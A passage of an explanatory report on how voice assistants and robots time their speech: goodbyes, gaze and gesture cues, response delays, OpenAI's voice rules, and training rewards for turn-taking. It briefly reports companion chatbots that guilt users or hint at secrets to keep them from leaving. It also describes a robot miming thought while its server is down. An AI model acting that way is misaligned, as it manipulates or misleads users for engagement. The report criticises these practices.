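An assistant should still be able to add something after a goodbye. Cha and colleagues mention that Amazon had announced an Alexa feature that could suggest locking the door when the user says "goodnight". The user didn't ask for the suggestion, and it slightly prolongs the conversation, but it helps her and she can answer it in a word. One way to distinguish it from the companion apps' replies is to ask whether the company would still want the assistant to say it if longer conversations earned the company nothing. The company would still want the reminder about the door, but not a chatbot's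 hint about a secret it will reveal only if the user stays.

California law requires some chatbots to speak without being asked. Under SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect on 1 January 2026, if a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must by default remind the user to take a break, and say that it is not human, at least every three hours of continuing interaction. These reminders work against the company's interest in a longer conversation.

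Three hours is a long time for a child to talk to a chatbot, and a fixed interval doesn't depend on what the child is doing. It also doesn't address the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found. If a teenager says goodbye after 20 minutes and the chatbot persuades her to stay for another hour, she still won't have reached the first reminder. A rule that chatbots must accept a goodbye would address this more directly. It would also be easier to follow than most norms about timing, because the user has said she is finished.

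The law would probably not cover Marta's kitchen assistant, even if her son used it, because it exempts stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that neither maintain a relationship across conversations nor tend to provoke emotional responses. That exemption made sense for a device that set timers and played music. It will be harder to apply to a speaker that remembers yesterday's conversation, sounds like a friend and asks the boy how school was when he comes in. The students in Cha and colleagues' study were most willing to talk when they had just come in.

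## What changes when the assistant has a body?

A body lets an assistant show silently that it is listening, thinking or about to speak. A robot can keep its turn during a pause by looking away or peering into the oven, while the same pause from a smart speaker would seem like a fault. With a camera, the robot can also read the same signals in people. But moving takes time and makes noise, and a robot can interrupt somebody by reaching out too soon.

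### Holding the floor without sound

Speakers tend to look away as they start talking and look back at their partner as they finish, according to *Speaking and Listening with the Eyes*. Kendrick, Holler and Levinson (2023), in *Turn-taking in human face-to-face interaction is multimodal*, measured how such behaviour relates to who speaks next. They recorded pairs of English speakers who knew each other and wore eye-tracking glasses. In about five minutes from each of ten conversations, they marked 2,131 possible completion points, using only the sound. The other person took the turn at 42% of them, but the share depended on what the speaker was doing:

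| Speaker's behaviour at the possible completion point | Other person took the turn |
|---|---|
| Looking at the other person | 48% |
| Looking away | 33% |
| Not gesturing | 44% |
| Beginning a gesture or in the middle of one | 25% |

Looking at someone is therefore a weak invitation to speak, while looking away or gesturing is a better sign that the speaker will continue. In one recording, a woman wonders whether a researcher ever watched someone film themselves "juggling for two minutes". Her sentence could have ended there, but her hands are still juggling imaginary balls, and her partner lets her go on.

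These figures don't prove that listeners hold back because of what they see. A speaker with more to say may both look away and start her next sentence quickly, leaving nobody time to come in. Results with virtual agents are also mixed. Kendrick and colleagues cite experiments that did not support the idea that gaze regulates turns. *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026) cites a 2013 study in which agents that looked away at well-chosen moments during pauses seemed to be thinking, and kept the floor better than agents that stared.

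Replies also came faster after turns with a gesture, with an average gap of 132 milliseconds, compared with 283 after turns without one. The speaker's gaze made no difference to speed. Stivers and colleagues had found quicker replies when the questioner was looking at the other person, but they studied only questions, which may explain the discrepancy. Some researchers think gaze has more to do with what a speaker is doing than with whose turn it is. *Visual bodily signals as core devices for coordinating minds in interaction* describes their view that a questioner keeps looking until the answer is complete.

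A robot that treated eye contact as permission to speak would often be wrong, because speakers also look at listeners to check that they understand. It would do better to treat a speaker's averted eyes and moving hands as reasons to wait. This approach may need adjusting outside the English-speaking world, because gaze habits could differ there, as habits of silence do.

### Who speaks next in a group?

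When several people are talking, a speaker can choose who talks next by looking at that person. *Predicting Turn-Taking Outcomes in Multi-Party Conversation* (2026) cites research in which shifts of gaze and head direction predicted who would speak next, often several hundred milliseconds before they started. If Marta asks "When are we eating?" with her mother, her son and a robot in the kitchen, where she looks may be the only clue to whom she is asking.

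The robot's own gaze matters for the same reason. If it asks who wants soup while its head is still turned towards the boy, the grandmother may reasonably think the question wasn't for her.

Qi and Skantze (2026), in *AVCC*, tested how well people and models can predict the next speaker from one camera and one microphone, which is what a typical robot has. They used online videos of podcasts, round tables and gaming commentary. 154 people watched clips of up to ten seconds that stopped as somebody fell silent, then picked who would speak next. On average, they were right 63% of the time with two speakers and 57% with three, compared with 50% and 33% for guessing. A model called MuVAP, which adds video to voice activity projection, did slightly better, at 67.5% and 59.4%.

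Video helped less than one might expect. On the simpler question of whether the speaker would change at all, MuVAP scored 67.9% and a similar model without video scored 66.5%. Saga and Pelachaud ran a similar test on French video calls recorded with a separate camera and microphone for each person. Adding facial movements raised accuracy on that question from 71% to 76%, but also adding head, gaze and body position lowered it to 73.5%. With only 21 conversations, the model may not have had enough examples to learn from.

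A robot that relied on MuVAP would also tend to speak when someone had only paused. MuVAP wrongly predicted a change of speaker in 41% of the silences after which the same person went on. The viewers made this mistake in 36% of those silences, but they missed more of the real changes.

A robot has one advantage over both because it can keep watching during the silence. Many of the cases the viewers disagreed on were open questions to the group or barge-ins, where the only clue was that the next speaker began to move just before the silence. A robot that waits a moment to see whether anybody leans forward or opens their mouth could avoid talking over people in some of these cases.

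### Turn-taking models in a talking robot

Predicting a recorded conversation is easier than taking part in a live one. In *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction*, Skantze and Irfan (2025) put two models into Furhat, a robot head with a mechanical neck and an animated face projected onto a mask. TurnGPT judges from the words whether a turn sounds finished, and Voice Activity Projection forecasts from the sound who will speak. Thirty-nine native English speakers, aged 20 to 73, each talked to two versions of the robot for seven minutes about an ethical dilemma, such as whether lying is ever right. The researchers chose these topics because people pause to think about them.

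One version waited for about a second of silence before it began to produce a reply. It couldn't hear interruptions, so a red light showed when it wasn't listening. The other version used the two models. It could start speaking half a second after the user finished, or wait up to three seconds if she seemed to have more to say. It drafted replies while she was still talking so that it would have one ready, and threw them away if her next words changed the meaning.

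| | With turn-taking models | With silence timer |
|---|---|---|
| Median response time | 1.5 s | 2.7 s |
| Most common response time | 0.6 s | 2.6 s |
| Robot turns that interrupted the user | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| Participants who preferred it | 27 | 9 |

The other three had no preference. A silence timer can usually reduce interruptions only by making people wait longer, so reducing both interruptions and waiting is impressive. Oddly, people did not find the faster version significantly faster. Skantze and Irfan suggest that the robot was asking most of the questions, so people may have found it natural for the robot to take time over the next one.

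The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the models' predictions. The version that used them also prepared its replies early and allowed interruptions, and the researchers told people to talk to it as they would to a human. Participants marked where they felt interrupted, including places where the red light had made them stop. Fourteen complained that the timer version gave them too little time to speak or made them rush. But six people liked how the red light paced the conversation, so some users may want a light as well as better timing.

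The robot also used its gaze to hold the floor. With the timer, it looked away at every pause in its own speech. The other version ran the robot's voice through the sound model and looked away only where a listener might think it had finished. It did not look away after "I am a huge fan of action movies", because its voice made clear that more was coming. It looked away after "especially ones with epic adventure scenes!" because it sounded finished but still had a question to ask. A smart speaker could use the same check to find where people might interrupt, but it would have to change its voice to prevent this.

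### How long will people wait for a robot?

Shiwa, Kanda and colleagues found in *How Quickly Should Communication Robots Respond?* (2009) that people most liked a robot that answered after one second. Their impressions hardly changed for waits of up to a second, and the researchers advised replying within two. When the robot took longer, a filler such as the Japanese *etto* (roughly "well…" or "uh…") made people judge the wait less harshly.

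People were talking to a very different kind of machine then, but newer experiments with virtual characters, which have visible bodies but not physical ones, suggest the same thing. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people talk to nine characters in virtual reality, who answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Some characters waited silently, some showed a loading icon and played a processing sound, and some touched their chin or the back of their head and said something like "Hmm, let's see".

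At the two longer delays, the characters who hummed and gestured seemed quicker to respond than those who did nothing. The icon and sound made no significant difference. The fillers didn't significantly improve anything else, such as how competent the characters seemed or whether people wanted to talk to them again. When asked which character they liked least, 33 of the 54 people picked one with the longest delay. Fillers can therefore make a long wait more bearable, but they don't make up for a slow reply.

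At shorter delays, a gesture may work better without the "hmm". Arora and colleagues had 18 people talk to a virtual friend in a café who took about two seconds to reply. During the wait he did nothing, uttered a random filler, had a loading icon over his head, or tapped his fingers or folded his arms and looked around. Afterwards people rated him from 1 to 5:

| During the wait | How lively he seemed | How humanlike he seemed |
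|---|---|---|
| Gesture | 4.22 | 3.83 |
| Nothing | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| Spoken filler | 3.44 | 3.39 |
| Loading icon | 3.39 | 3.00 |

People found the assistant significantly livelier when it used gestures than when it used fillers or an icon, and they found the gestures less distracting. One participant said, "I didn't mind waiting when he looked like he was thinking". The advantage of gestures over doing nothing was not statistically significant, but with only 18 participants, the study could have detected only a large difference.

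Children may be more forgiving of fillers. *Conversational Fillers for Response Delay Amelioration in Child-Robot Interaction*, a master's thesis, tested "um" and "hmm" with thoughtful or acknowledging gestures on nine- and ten-year-olds. The robot seemed faster and more likeable to them, and no less intelligent.

It would be sensible for a robot to show at once that it has heard, by a look or a small movement, and to add words only if the wait is likely to last several seconds. This also avoids "um" and "well", which people often say before a refusal. The choice of gesture matters too, because some gestures, such as finger-tapping, are common signs of impatience. If Marta had just asked the robot to repeat something, she might take finger-tapping for impatience rather than thinking.

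### An assistant you address by looking at it

Smart glasses and headsets can use gaze to work out whether the wearer is talking to the assistant or to the person beside her. Ma, Zhang and Ishiguro (2026) tested this in *Beyond Activation* with a virtual figure about 20 centimetres tall, shown through a headset. Most of the 25 participants placed it near their papers and below eye level, typically about 70 centimetres away. To talk to it, they looked at it until it waved and began to glow. They set how long they had to look, choosing times from 0.1 to 1.8 seconds.

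The participants then planned a trip with a partner and consulted the assistant while planning. Of 496 remarks meant for the assistant, 467 began while it was listening, six began before it was ready, and 23 began after it had stopped listening. Sixteen of the 25 participants spoke too late at least once.

This happened because the glow was on the figure, and by then people were looking at their maps or their partner. The assistant stopped listening about one second after they looked away if nobody had spoken, or about three and a half seconds after the last speech. Most of the failures were follow-up questions that people had paused to think about. Ma and colleagues recommend a short sound, a vibration or a mark at the edge of the wearer's view to show that the assistant has stopped listening.

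Having the assistant keep listening after people looked away was a good design choice. In 102 cases, people looked elsewhere before they spoke, as they often do in conversation, and the assistant was still listening in 79 of them. A stricter design that required people to keep looking would have missed all 102 remarks. But the study did not compare gaze with a wake word, and because it recorded only 20 events per person, it can't show how often casual glances would activate the assistant over a whole day.

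### Beeps, motors and the road ahead

Gaze is much less useful in a car, because a driver should be watching the road whether she is talking to the car, a passenger or herself, so the system has to rely more on sounds. Van Over and colleagues studied people using an in-car system and found that non-speech sounds caused trouble, as did cues to the end of a turn, which vary between cultures. A driver who hasn't learned that a beep means "speak now" may take it for an error and wait in silence while the system waits for her.

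A robot also makes unintended sounds. Its motors may whirr when it turns its head, and people nearby could take this as a sign that it is about to act. If the noise reaches its microphone, it can drown out a quiet "mhm" or be mistaken for speech. People in noisy places rely more on sight and take turns more slowly, according to research cited in *Adaptions in eye-movement behavior during face-to-face communication in noise*. A robot with loud motors should therefore allow longer gaps while it is moving, or keep still when somebody is about to answer.

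Movement also adds a delay. If a robot's neck takes 0.4 seconds to turn and the robot starts turning only when it starts to speak, its first words may seem addressed to whoever it was facing before. To avoid this, the robot has to start turning earlier, which means deciding whom to address before its sentence is ready.

### Which voice findings carry over?

Methods that predict the end of a turn from words and sound also work well for assistants with bodies. The audio model in Skantze and Irfan's robot was trained on American telephone calls, where the speakers couldn't see each other, and it still worked face to face. The case for giving some people more time also still applies, because a person who stutters needs as long to get past a block with a robot as with a smart speaker.

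Fixed limits on silence transfer less well to assistants with bodies. Three seconds of silence suggests a lost connection if the assistant is a speaker on the counter, but not if it is a robot visibly checking the oven. Visible activity can explain a silence only if it is real or at least honest. If a robot strokes its chin as if thinking while its server is down, Marta will keep waiting for an answer that isn't coming.

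Backchannels change more. A robot can nod through Marta's story without talking over her, and its camera can pick up the nods of listeners who say little. It can also offer unasked help more gently by stopping in the doorway and looking at her, which lets her decide whether to look back. A robot that rolls right up to her is harder to ignore than a voice from across the room, so it should need a stronger reason to approach her than to speak.

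### When moving is the interruption

In a shared physical task, people take turns with their hands as well as their voices. Suppose Marta has asked a kitchen robot to pass the flour, and its arm needs 1.5 seconds to reach her. If it starts when she holds out her hand, she waits 1.5 seconds. If it starts a second earlier, when she begins to wipe the dough off her fingers, she waits only half a second. As in conversation, a quick response depends on predicting when the other person will be ready.

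But a wrong prediction is more disruptive when the assistant acts on it by moving. Skantze and Irfan's robot could draft a reply without the user noticing and discard it if the user went on talking, but a reaching arm is visible and takes up space. If Marta was only wiping her fingers to turn a page of the recipe, the arm is now between her and the book, and she has to stop.

The robot can reduce this risk by doing the harmless part early. It can fetch the flour and hold it close to its own body, which commits neither of them to a handover. It should reach into her space only when she looks at the flour or holds out a hand, and let go only when it senses her take the weight. If she isn't ready, she can leave the robot waiting without having to fend it off.

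A voice assistant can yield just by stopping, but a robot that freezes with its arm across the worktop is still in the way. If Marta pushes the arm aside, that is the physical equivalent of a barge-in, and the robot should stop and draw the arm back. If it is holding something hot or heavy, a sudden withdrawal could hurt her, so it should keep its grip, move slowly, and tell her what it is doing.

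## How can timing norms be written down?

Developers can express a timing norm as an instruction in words, a number in a turn detector, or a recorded example. Words work fairly well for explaining when an assistant has a good reason to speak and whose wishes come first, but badly for specifying a wait to a few tenths of a second. OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave in voice conversations cover what the assistant says much more fully than when it says it.

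### OpenAI's rules for voice

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 gives every rule a level of authority, which determines who can override it. Nobody can override a root rule, and only OpenAI can change a system rule. Developer rules, user rules and guidelines rank below these, in that order. A user or developer has to override a user-level rule explicitly, but context alone can override a guideline. For instance, the guideline against swearing no longer applies if someone asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate.

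Most of the rules that affect the rhythm of a spoken conversation are guidelines:

| Rule | Level | What the assistant does in OpenAI's example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep spoken replies conversational and reasonably short | Guideline | Answers a question about an old arcade game without reciting its history |
| Follow the back-and-forth of spoken conversation | Guideline | Gives a brief overview of planning a birthday party, then asks whether the user wants a detailed list |
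| After an accidental interruption, carry on from the same place | Guideline | Resumes an explanation of the colour of the sky |
| Don't make personal comments that nobody asked for | Guideline | Helps with algebra without remarking that the television is on |
| When the user says goodbye, say goodbye | User | Answers "Talk to you later!" with "talk to you soon!" |

In the interruption example, the assistant has explained that the sky can be blue on a clear day and has just started to describe cloudy days when the user calls out, "See you later, Terry!" The assistant pauses. The user apologises, says she was talking to someone else and asks the assistant to continue. It resumes with cloudy days, as starting the whole explanation again would break the rule.

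Marta's assistant should do the same after she tells her son to put down something hot. But the user in the example makes this easy because she explains whom she was talking to and invites the assistant to go on. Marta might just turn back to the dough, and the rule doesn't cover how long the assistant should wait before it resumes.

The goodbye rule is more definite. OpenAI counts "Is there anything else I can help you with?" as a violation after "Talk to you later!", but allows a similar offer after just "thank you". A companion chatbot that followed this rule could not use the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found. Because the rule is only at user level, a developer can switch it off with an explicit instruction. A chatbot designed to make people feel guilty about leaving might still violate a root rule that OpenAI added in the October version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release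 Notes*, that rule discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

Taken literally, the goodbye rule would also stop an assistant from answering "goodnight" with a suggestion to lock the door. Marta could ask for the reminder in advance, but most people would probably want the exception without having to ask.

### What the rules leave out

OpenAI's voice and style rules don't specify how long the assistant should wait before replying, when it should backchannel or when it may interrupt. They also don't address whether any of this should vary with language or culture.

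These omissions made sense in October 2025. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the Spec describes the model, not the entire product. When ChatGPT's voice mode relied on a separate detector, timing belonged to the rest of the product, and the model only had to decide what to say. The Spec's definitions fit that arrangement because they treat a conversation as a list of messages, each with a sender and some content, with no way to record that two messages overlapped.

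GPT-Live controls when it speaks, so timing is now part of the model's behaviour. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026, a month after launching GPT-Live. Its summary of the changes covers topics such as teenagers and false premises but doesn't mention voice.

OpenAI argues that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. Similarly, without a published rule on waiting, a user whom ChatGPT cuts off can't tell whether she has run into a timing fault or a norm choice. Outsiders also can't look up how well the models follow the existing voice rules. OpenAI's public test suite has 596 prompts, but they cover only text conversations (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*).

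A laboratory's general rules may not be the natural place for timing norms. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the published rules for its Claude models, that some models it has built for specialised uses don't fully fit the document. The same could be true of a voice model, and its timing rules would then have to go somewhere else.

### The controls developers have

Developers who build voice products make many timing choices themselves. Microsoft's Voice Live service lets them use turn detectors from Microsoft or OpenAI, with settings such as these:

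| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Silence that ends a turn | A number of milliseconds (500 in Microsoft's example) |
| Longest wait for more speech | A number of milliseconds (1,000 by default) |
| Eagerness to reply | Low, medium or high (medium by default) |
| Barge-in | On or off (off by default) |
| Shortening the log after an interruption | On or off (off by default) |

The defaults matter because many developers will probably never change them. With barge-in off, the assistant would keep talking when Marta says "no, wait". When a user interrupts, the log setting removes the text she hasn't heard, which would help prevent mistaken deals like those in Popoca Moran and colleagues' freight calls.

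Microsoft's multilingual detector supports ten languages, including Japanese and Hindi but not Danish or Turkish. The company lists the same default maximum wait for every language.

A voice model may also need an explicit way to stay silent. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model that takes turns, warns that voice agents tend to respond by default, even when the sound is hold music or a television. It recommends giving the model a software tool that does nothing. When a sound needs no answer, the model can call this tool instead of saying "I didn't catch that".

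GPT-Live works differently. In OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live*, the company tells developers to remove the commands they used to trigger each spoken turn, because the model now decides when to speak. Turn-taking instructions go into the prompt. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* provides a template with separate headings for backchannels and interruptions, along with sample prompts for different characters:

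- A fractions tutor listens mostly in silence. Its occasional "mm-hm" should sound neutral, so that it doesn't suggest the learner's answer is right.
- A fitness coach gives roughly eight to twelve small reactions in half a minute, or about one every three seconds.
- A debate partner starts objecting as soon as it can identify the user's claim, without waiting for a pause. If the user says "wait" or asks to finish, it stops at once.

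Developers can also set separate rules for when the assistant may interrupt and how it yields. If the assistant should rarely interrupt, OpenAI suggests allowing an interruption only when it "materially improves the exchange", for example by preventing a major misunderstanding.

These prompts can express norms that a silence timer can't, but OpenAI warns that they "do not provide precise control over when [the model] stops speaking", and that the model may keep talking briefly after an interruption. If a product must be silent at some point, the company advises developers to enforce this in their own software by controlling what the application plays.

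### Why a timing rule is hard to write

A rule that tells the assistant to reply 1.5 seconds after the user stops talking has the same problem as a silence timer: no fixed wait suits every pause. The number is also ambiguous unless the rule specifies where to measure it. If sound takes 0.15 seconds to reach the server and the reply takes another 0.15 seconds to come back, a server that waits 1.5 seconds leaves the user with 1.8 seconds of silence.

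A word such as "promptly" avoids false precision, but Danish and Japanese speakers, for instance, would expect different delays. OpenAI's standard for a rule is that one reader should be able to write an answer that another recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. "Reply promptly" doesn't meet that standard, because two reasonable people could hear the same 800-millisecond gap and disagree about whether the reply was prompt.

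Examples can usually make a vague rule clearer, and OpenAI relies on them heavily, but a written dialogue doesn't show how long a pause lasts. The assistant's pause for Terry appears only as a stage direction, which would look the same whether the pause lasted half a second or five. The examples in the GPT-Live guide show timing better because they are recordings. Many put the caller and the assistant on separate rows of one timeline, so a developer can see where they overlap. A pair of recordings that differed only in the length of one pause would be even clearer.

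A model can follow "be brief" by planning a short answer, but backchannelling and yielding depend on choices it makes many times a second, often before it has any words to plan. An instruction in the prompt can make speech or silence more likely at each choice, but it can't schedule a particular "mhm". Developers can also turn the rule into a reward during training, though they then have to define the reward precisely. In the coach's prompt, OpenAI adds that eight to twelve reactions is "intent, not a count to say aloud", presumably because the model might otherwise count aloud.

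Rules can also interfere with each other. OpenAI warns that a ban on all overlapping speech can suppress backchannels the developer wanted. GPT-Realtime-2 follows words such as "always" and "never" so literally that broad rules can have surprising effects. For example, "Always let the user finish" would forbid the assistant from interrupting with a warning about bleach. OpenAI therefore recommends rules that combine a trigger, an action and an exception.

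### A draft specification

A short specification for a household assistant such as Marta's might look like this:

- Default: when somebody asks the assistant for something, it starts replying within one second, as the user hears it. If her words or voice suggest that she has more to say, it waits for up to three seconds.
- Condition: if nobody in the conversation has asked it for anything, it leaves the silence alone. After ten seconds, it may say one short sentence to someone who was talking to it, to show that it is still there.
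- Override: if somebody seems about to cause a serious injury, and waiting could make a warning too late, it speaks at once, even over them. It names the danger first and then stops.
- Ranking: the override comes first, then anything the user has requested about timing, then the condition, then the default. If the assistant can't tell which applies, it waits.

The one-second limit fits what people liked in Shiwa and colleagues' robot experiment, and three seconds is the longest that Skantze and Irfan's robot waited. The ten-second figure is a guess. A developer could adjust all three numbers through any of the four adaptation policies. Reminders and other proactive speech would need a separate rule.

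### A grieving user

Marta says, "My aunt died on Tuesday. I keep thinking I should have phoned", then falls silent. She sounds finished but hasn't asked for anything, so the condition applies and the assistant stays quiet. If it treated her words as a request, it would answer within a second, quite possibly with advice.

OpenAI's example of a good text reply to a bereaved user offers sympathy, then suggests a support group, a therapist, a journal and a photo album. The reply is more than 170 words long and would take over a minute to say aloud at 150 words a minute. The voice guidelines would presumably shorten it, but they wouldn't make the assistant wait before replying.

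Saying nothing at all is also wrong, because ten seconds of silence straight after the news could seem cold or make Marta think the connection had failed. A friend would probably say "I'm so sorry" and then be quiet. The condition should therefore let the assistant acknowledge something painful in a few words before it stays quiet.

After ten seconds, the assistant may add "I'm still here." But OpenAI's sample instructions for GPT-Realtime-2 tell the model not to say "I'm here" or "Take your time" when it hears only silence or background noise. That is sensible when a customer-service caller has gone to find an order number, but less so when someone is crying. A light that shows the assistant is listening would make such remarks unnecessary in either case.

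### A fast-talking group

Marta, her sister and her mother are planning lunch. They often talk over each other, and most replies come within about 0.2 seconds. When the sister asks who is bringing bread, the assistant stays silent because nobody has asked it for anything. This matches OpenAI's suggestion that assistants listening in the background be instructed to respond when the user addresses them or raises a supported topic, and otherwise to keep listening.

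Then Marta's mother asks the assistant when the bakery shuts. If it takes a full second to reply, the sister may already have been talking about dessert for 0.8 seconds. The assistant has met the one-second limit but missed its turn, and the draft doesn't cover what it should do next. It could wait for the next possible completion point and say "The bakery shuts at five," naming the bakery so that the answer is clear even though the topic has changed.

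The family may also disagree about how the assistant should behave. Suppose Marta has told it to jump in whenever it likes, and her mother has told it to let people finish. Their requests have the same rank, so under OpenAI's chain of command the later one would replace the earlier one. For timing, it seems better to follow the person who wants more time to speak, because ignoring her request could keep her from speaking, while ignoring Marta's would only make the assistant a little dull.

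### Someone about to mix dangerous chemicals

Marta asks the assistant to keep quiet while she cleans. A few minutes later she tells her son that she is going to pour the bleach into the bucket with the vinegar. She isn't talking to the assistant, so the condition and her request both require silence. But the override ranks above them, so the assistant says, "Don't mix those, it makes a toxic gas."

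The draft's last sentence tells the assistant to wait when in doubt. That would cause trouble here, because the assistant may be unsure whether Marta means to pour the bleach now or is only describing her plans. The ranking should therefore make an exception for doubts about safety.

OpenAI uses a similar tie-break, telling the model to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. That is safe for software that might delete somebody's files, but for a voice assistant inaction means silence, and Marta would pour without being warned. A duty to warn people therefore needs an explicit place in the ranking.

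The override also depends on understanding what Marta says. If she is reading the label aloud, "never mix with vinegar", an interruption would be a mistake, although the same dangerous words occur in both cases. A more precise time limit would not help the assistant tell the two apart.

### Who should set the defaults?

At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec. OpenAI says staff from a broad range of departments approve the final version, and that public feedback has led to many changes. Developers set their own rules within its limits. OpenAI gives them a lot of freedom, trusting that those who restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market".

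The market is a weak safeguard for good timing. People who phone a clinic can't choose its voice agent, and Brandt and Hazel's evidence suggests that second-language speakers tend to blame themselves when a conversation goes wrong. The clinic also has a small financial reason to hurry, because OpenAI charges developers five cents a minute for GPT-Live-1's voice layer. Waiting two seconds longer in each of 20 turns adds 40 seconds to a call, which costs about three cents, or more than $3,300 over 100,000 calls.

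In OpenAI's chain of command, developers' instructions also outrank users'. If the clinic tells its agent to answer immediately and a caller who stutters asks for more time, the clinic's instruction prevails if the two truly conflict. They may not, because models are supposed to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, and the agent might reasonably conclude that the clinic wouldn't want to rush her. For timing, though, a user's request for a longer wait should normally come first, except perhaps on an emergency line. The caller may be unable to finish her sentence without the extra time, while the clinic loses only a few seconds.

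OpenAI's policy for its own consumer products is that localisation should never override anything above guideline level. Most of the voice rules are guidelines, so a regional team could change the pace of conversation in its country, but not the rule about goodbyes, which ranks above a guideline. This seems reasonable, provided that people who live there have some say in what counts as a normal pace.

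The people a default cuts off most often should also have a say in choosing it. Lea and colleagues' figures suggest a practical way to consult them. Before choosing a default, a company could publish how often each of several waits would cut off people who stutter, second-language speakers and everyone else, and how much delay each wait would add. GPT-Live has no fixed wait, but OpenAI could measure how long it waits in practice and report how often it cuts off each group.

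## How can a model be trained to follow timing norms?

Developers can train a model to imitate the timing of recorded conversations, or let it try several timings and reward the better ones. Imitation tends to pass on the speakers' habits, including ones that suit an assistant badly. Rewards give developers more control, but they require a definition of good timing. So far, these definitions have mostly come from English-speaking strangers or from developers' own ideas of what is too slow.

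### Imitating recorded conversation

Diffuplex, the model in *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion*, learns timing from recorded conversations. It processes one speaker's audio in 80-millisecond slices and predicts, for each slice, whether the other speaker is listening, starting to talk, talking or stopping. Starts and stops are rare, so its developers gave them extra weight. Otherwise, a model could score well by predicting that nothing ever changes.

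The developers trained one version with the Fisher corpus, the American telephone calls that Cavalcanti and Skantze analysed, and one without it:

| | With Fisher | Without Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying | 0.40 s | 0.54 s |
| Delay before responding to an interruption | 0.24 s | 0.69 s |
| Took the turn when the user had finished | 93% | 100% |
| Took the turn in a mere pause (synthetic speech) | 68% | 38% |
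| Took the turn in a mere pause (real conversation) | 67% | 43% |

Training on the Fisher telephone calls made the model's replies 0.14 seconds faster, but the model also mistook far more pauses for the ends of turns. To match the callers' pace, a model has to respond almost as soon as the sound stops. The callers could predict the end of a turn from the words, but Diffuplex's developers think that fast-paced recordings teach a model to respond to the silence itself. Moshi and PersonaPlex (a relative of Moshi that can take on different voices and roles) also learned from such calls and have the same fault.

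Imitation can also make a model slower. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* reports that one model's reply time on a test with hesitant speakers rose from 7.3 to 14.2 seconds after its developers added Fisher calls and other natural conversations to its fine-tuning data. That model learned its words and timing together, while Diffuplex learned them separately, which may explain why the same calls had opposite effects. The callers replied quickly and stayed silent during most pauses, but neither model learned to do both.

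Casual calls are also poor examples of what an assistant should say, because the callers were chatting rather than helping each other with tasks.

Some of the timing in training data is synthetic. The slow model's training data also included synthetic conversations in which a simulated user interrupts about one in ten of the assistant's longer utterances. The assistant always stops about 0.64 seconds after the interruption begins. This delay sets a norm for how quickly an assistant should stop when interrupted, though it looks like a detail of data preparation.

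### Rewarding speed and restraint

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts, a formula scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRin*, used a formula with two parts:

- The interruption score is the share of the model's utterances that overlap the user's speech by no more than one second.
- The response score is the share of its utterances that begin within one second of the end of the user's latest utterance.

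The reward is the share of a model's utterances that avoid a long overlap multiplied by the share that are prompt. If eight of ten utterances avoid a long overlap and nine are prompt, the model earns 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Multiplying the shares keeps the model from making up for long overlaps with speed. A model that always jumped in might be prompt all ten times but avoid a long overlap only twice. It would earn 0.2, whereas averaging the two shares would give it 0.6.

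The usual way of applying such a reward raises or lowers the probability of every word in an attempt. If the model came in at the right moment with "you know", training makes "you know" more likely, although the words had nothing to do with the score. When Hsiao and colleagues trained Moshi this way, it answered a suggestion to discuss exercise with a ramble about a friend's dog in which "you know" kept coming back. (Plain imitation of their recordings was no better. That version's answer began "Joyful Veal Eh is beneficial".)

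ASPIRin reduces the model's choice to speech or silence. It adds up the model's raw scores for all the words in Moshi's text stream, does the same for the padding that represents silence, and trains only the choice between the two totals, so it doesn't reward particular words for good timing. The rate of repeated two-word sequences was 5.4%, compared with 11.7% for the usual method.

The effect on timing was more modest. These are the take-over rates:

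| | Moshi before training | Usual method | ASPIRin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in real conversation (lower is better) | 50% | 70% | 49% |
| Pause in synthetic speech (lower is better) | 47% | 64% | 48% |
| A backchannel would do (lower is better) | 44% | 71% | 36% |
| User has finished (higher is better) | 75% | 86% | 77% |
| User interrupts (higher is better) | 90% | 95% | 94% |

ASPIRin avoids the aggressive turn-taking that the usual method produces, but it handles pauses no better than Moshi did before training. A much simpler change, delaying the prompt by three seconds, had already reduced how often Moshi spoke during real pauses from 98% to 50%.

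One reason may be that the reward doesn't depend on whether the user had finished speaking. Suppose Marta stops after "and" to look in the cupboard, and half a second later the assistant says "Done." The reply is prompt and overlaps nothing, so it gets the full reward. The formula penalizes the mistake only if Marta resumes and the two overlap for more than a second. It also scores only what the model says, so it doesn't directly penalize ignoring a question.

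Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) trained Moshi and PersonaPlex with separate rewards for pauses, turn-taking, backchannels and interruptions. They added a reward for answer quality, judged by a language model, to keep what the models said from getting worse. Both models improved in live conversation as well as on recordings.

A reward can also treat any delay as a fault. In *CharDuplex*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play characters, using a timing reward that falls steadily from 1 for an instant reply to 0 for a reply after two seconds. The people in Shiwa and colleagues' robot experiment liked a one-second response best, but this formula would give that response only 0.5. It would always push the robot to reply faster, and would do the same to a model acting as a counsellor.

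One clear advantage of CharDuplex is that it trains the model with a simulated user whose next words depend on what the model has said so far. This user can object to being cut off, whereas a recorded one just carries on. A developer could presumably also give the simulated user habits such as pausing for three seconds or talking over people.

### DuplexPO: rewards at the moments that matter

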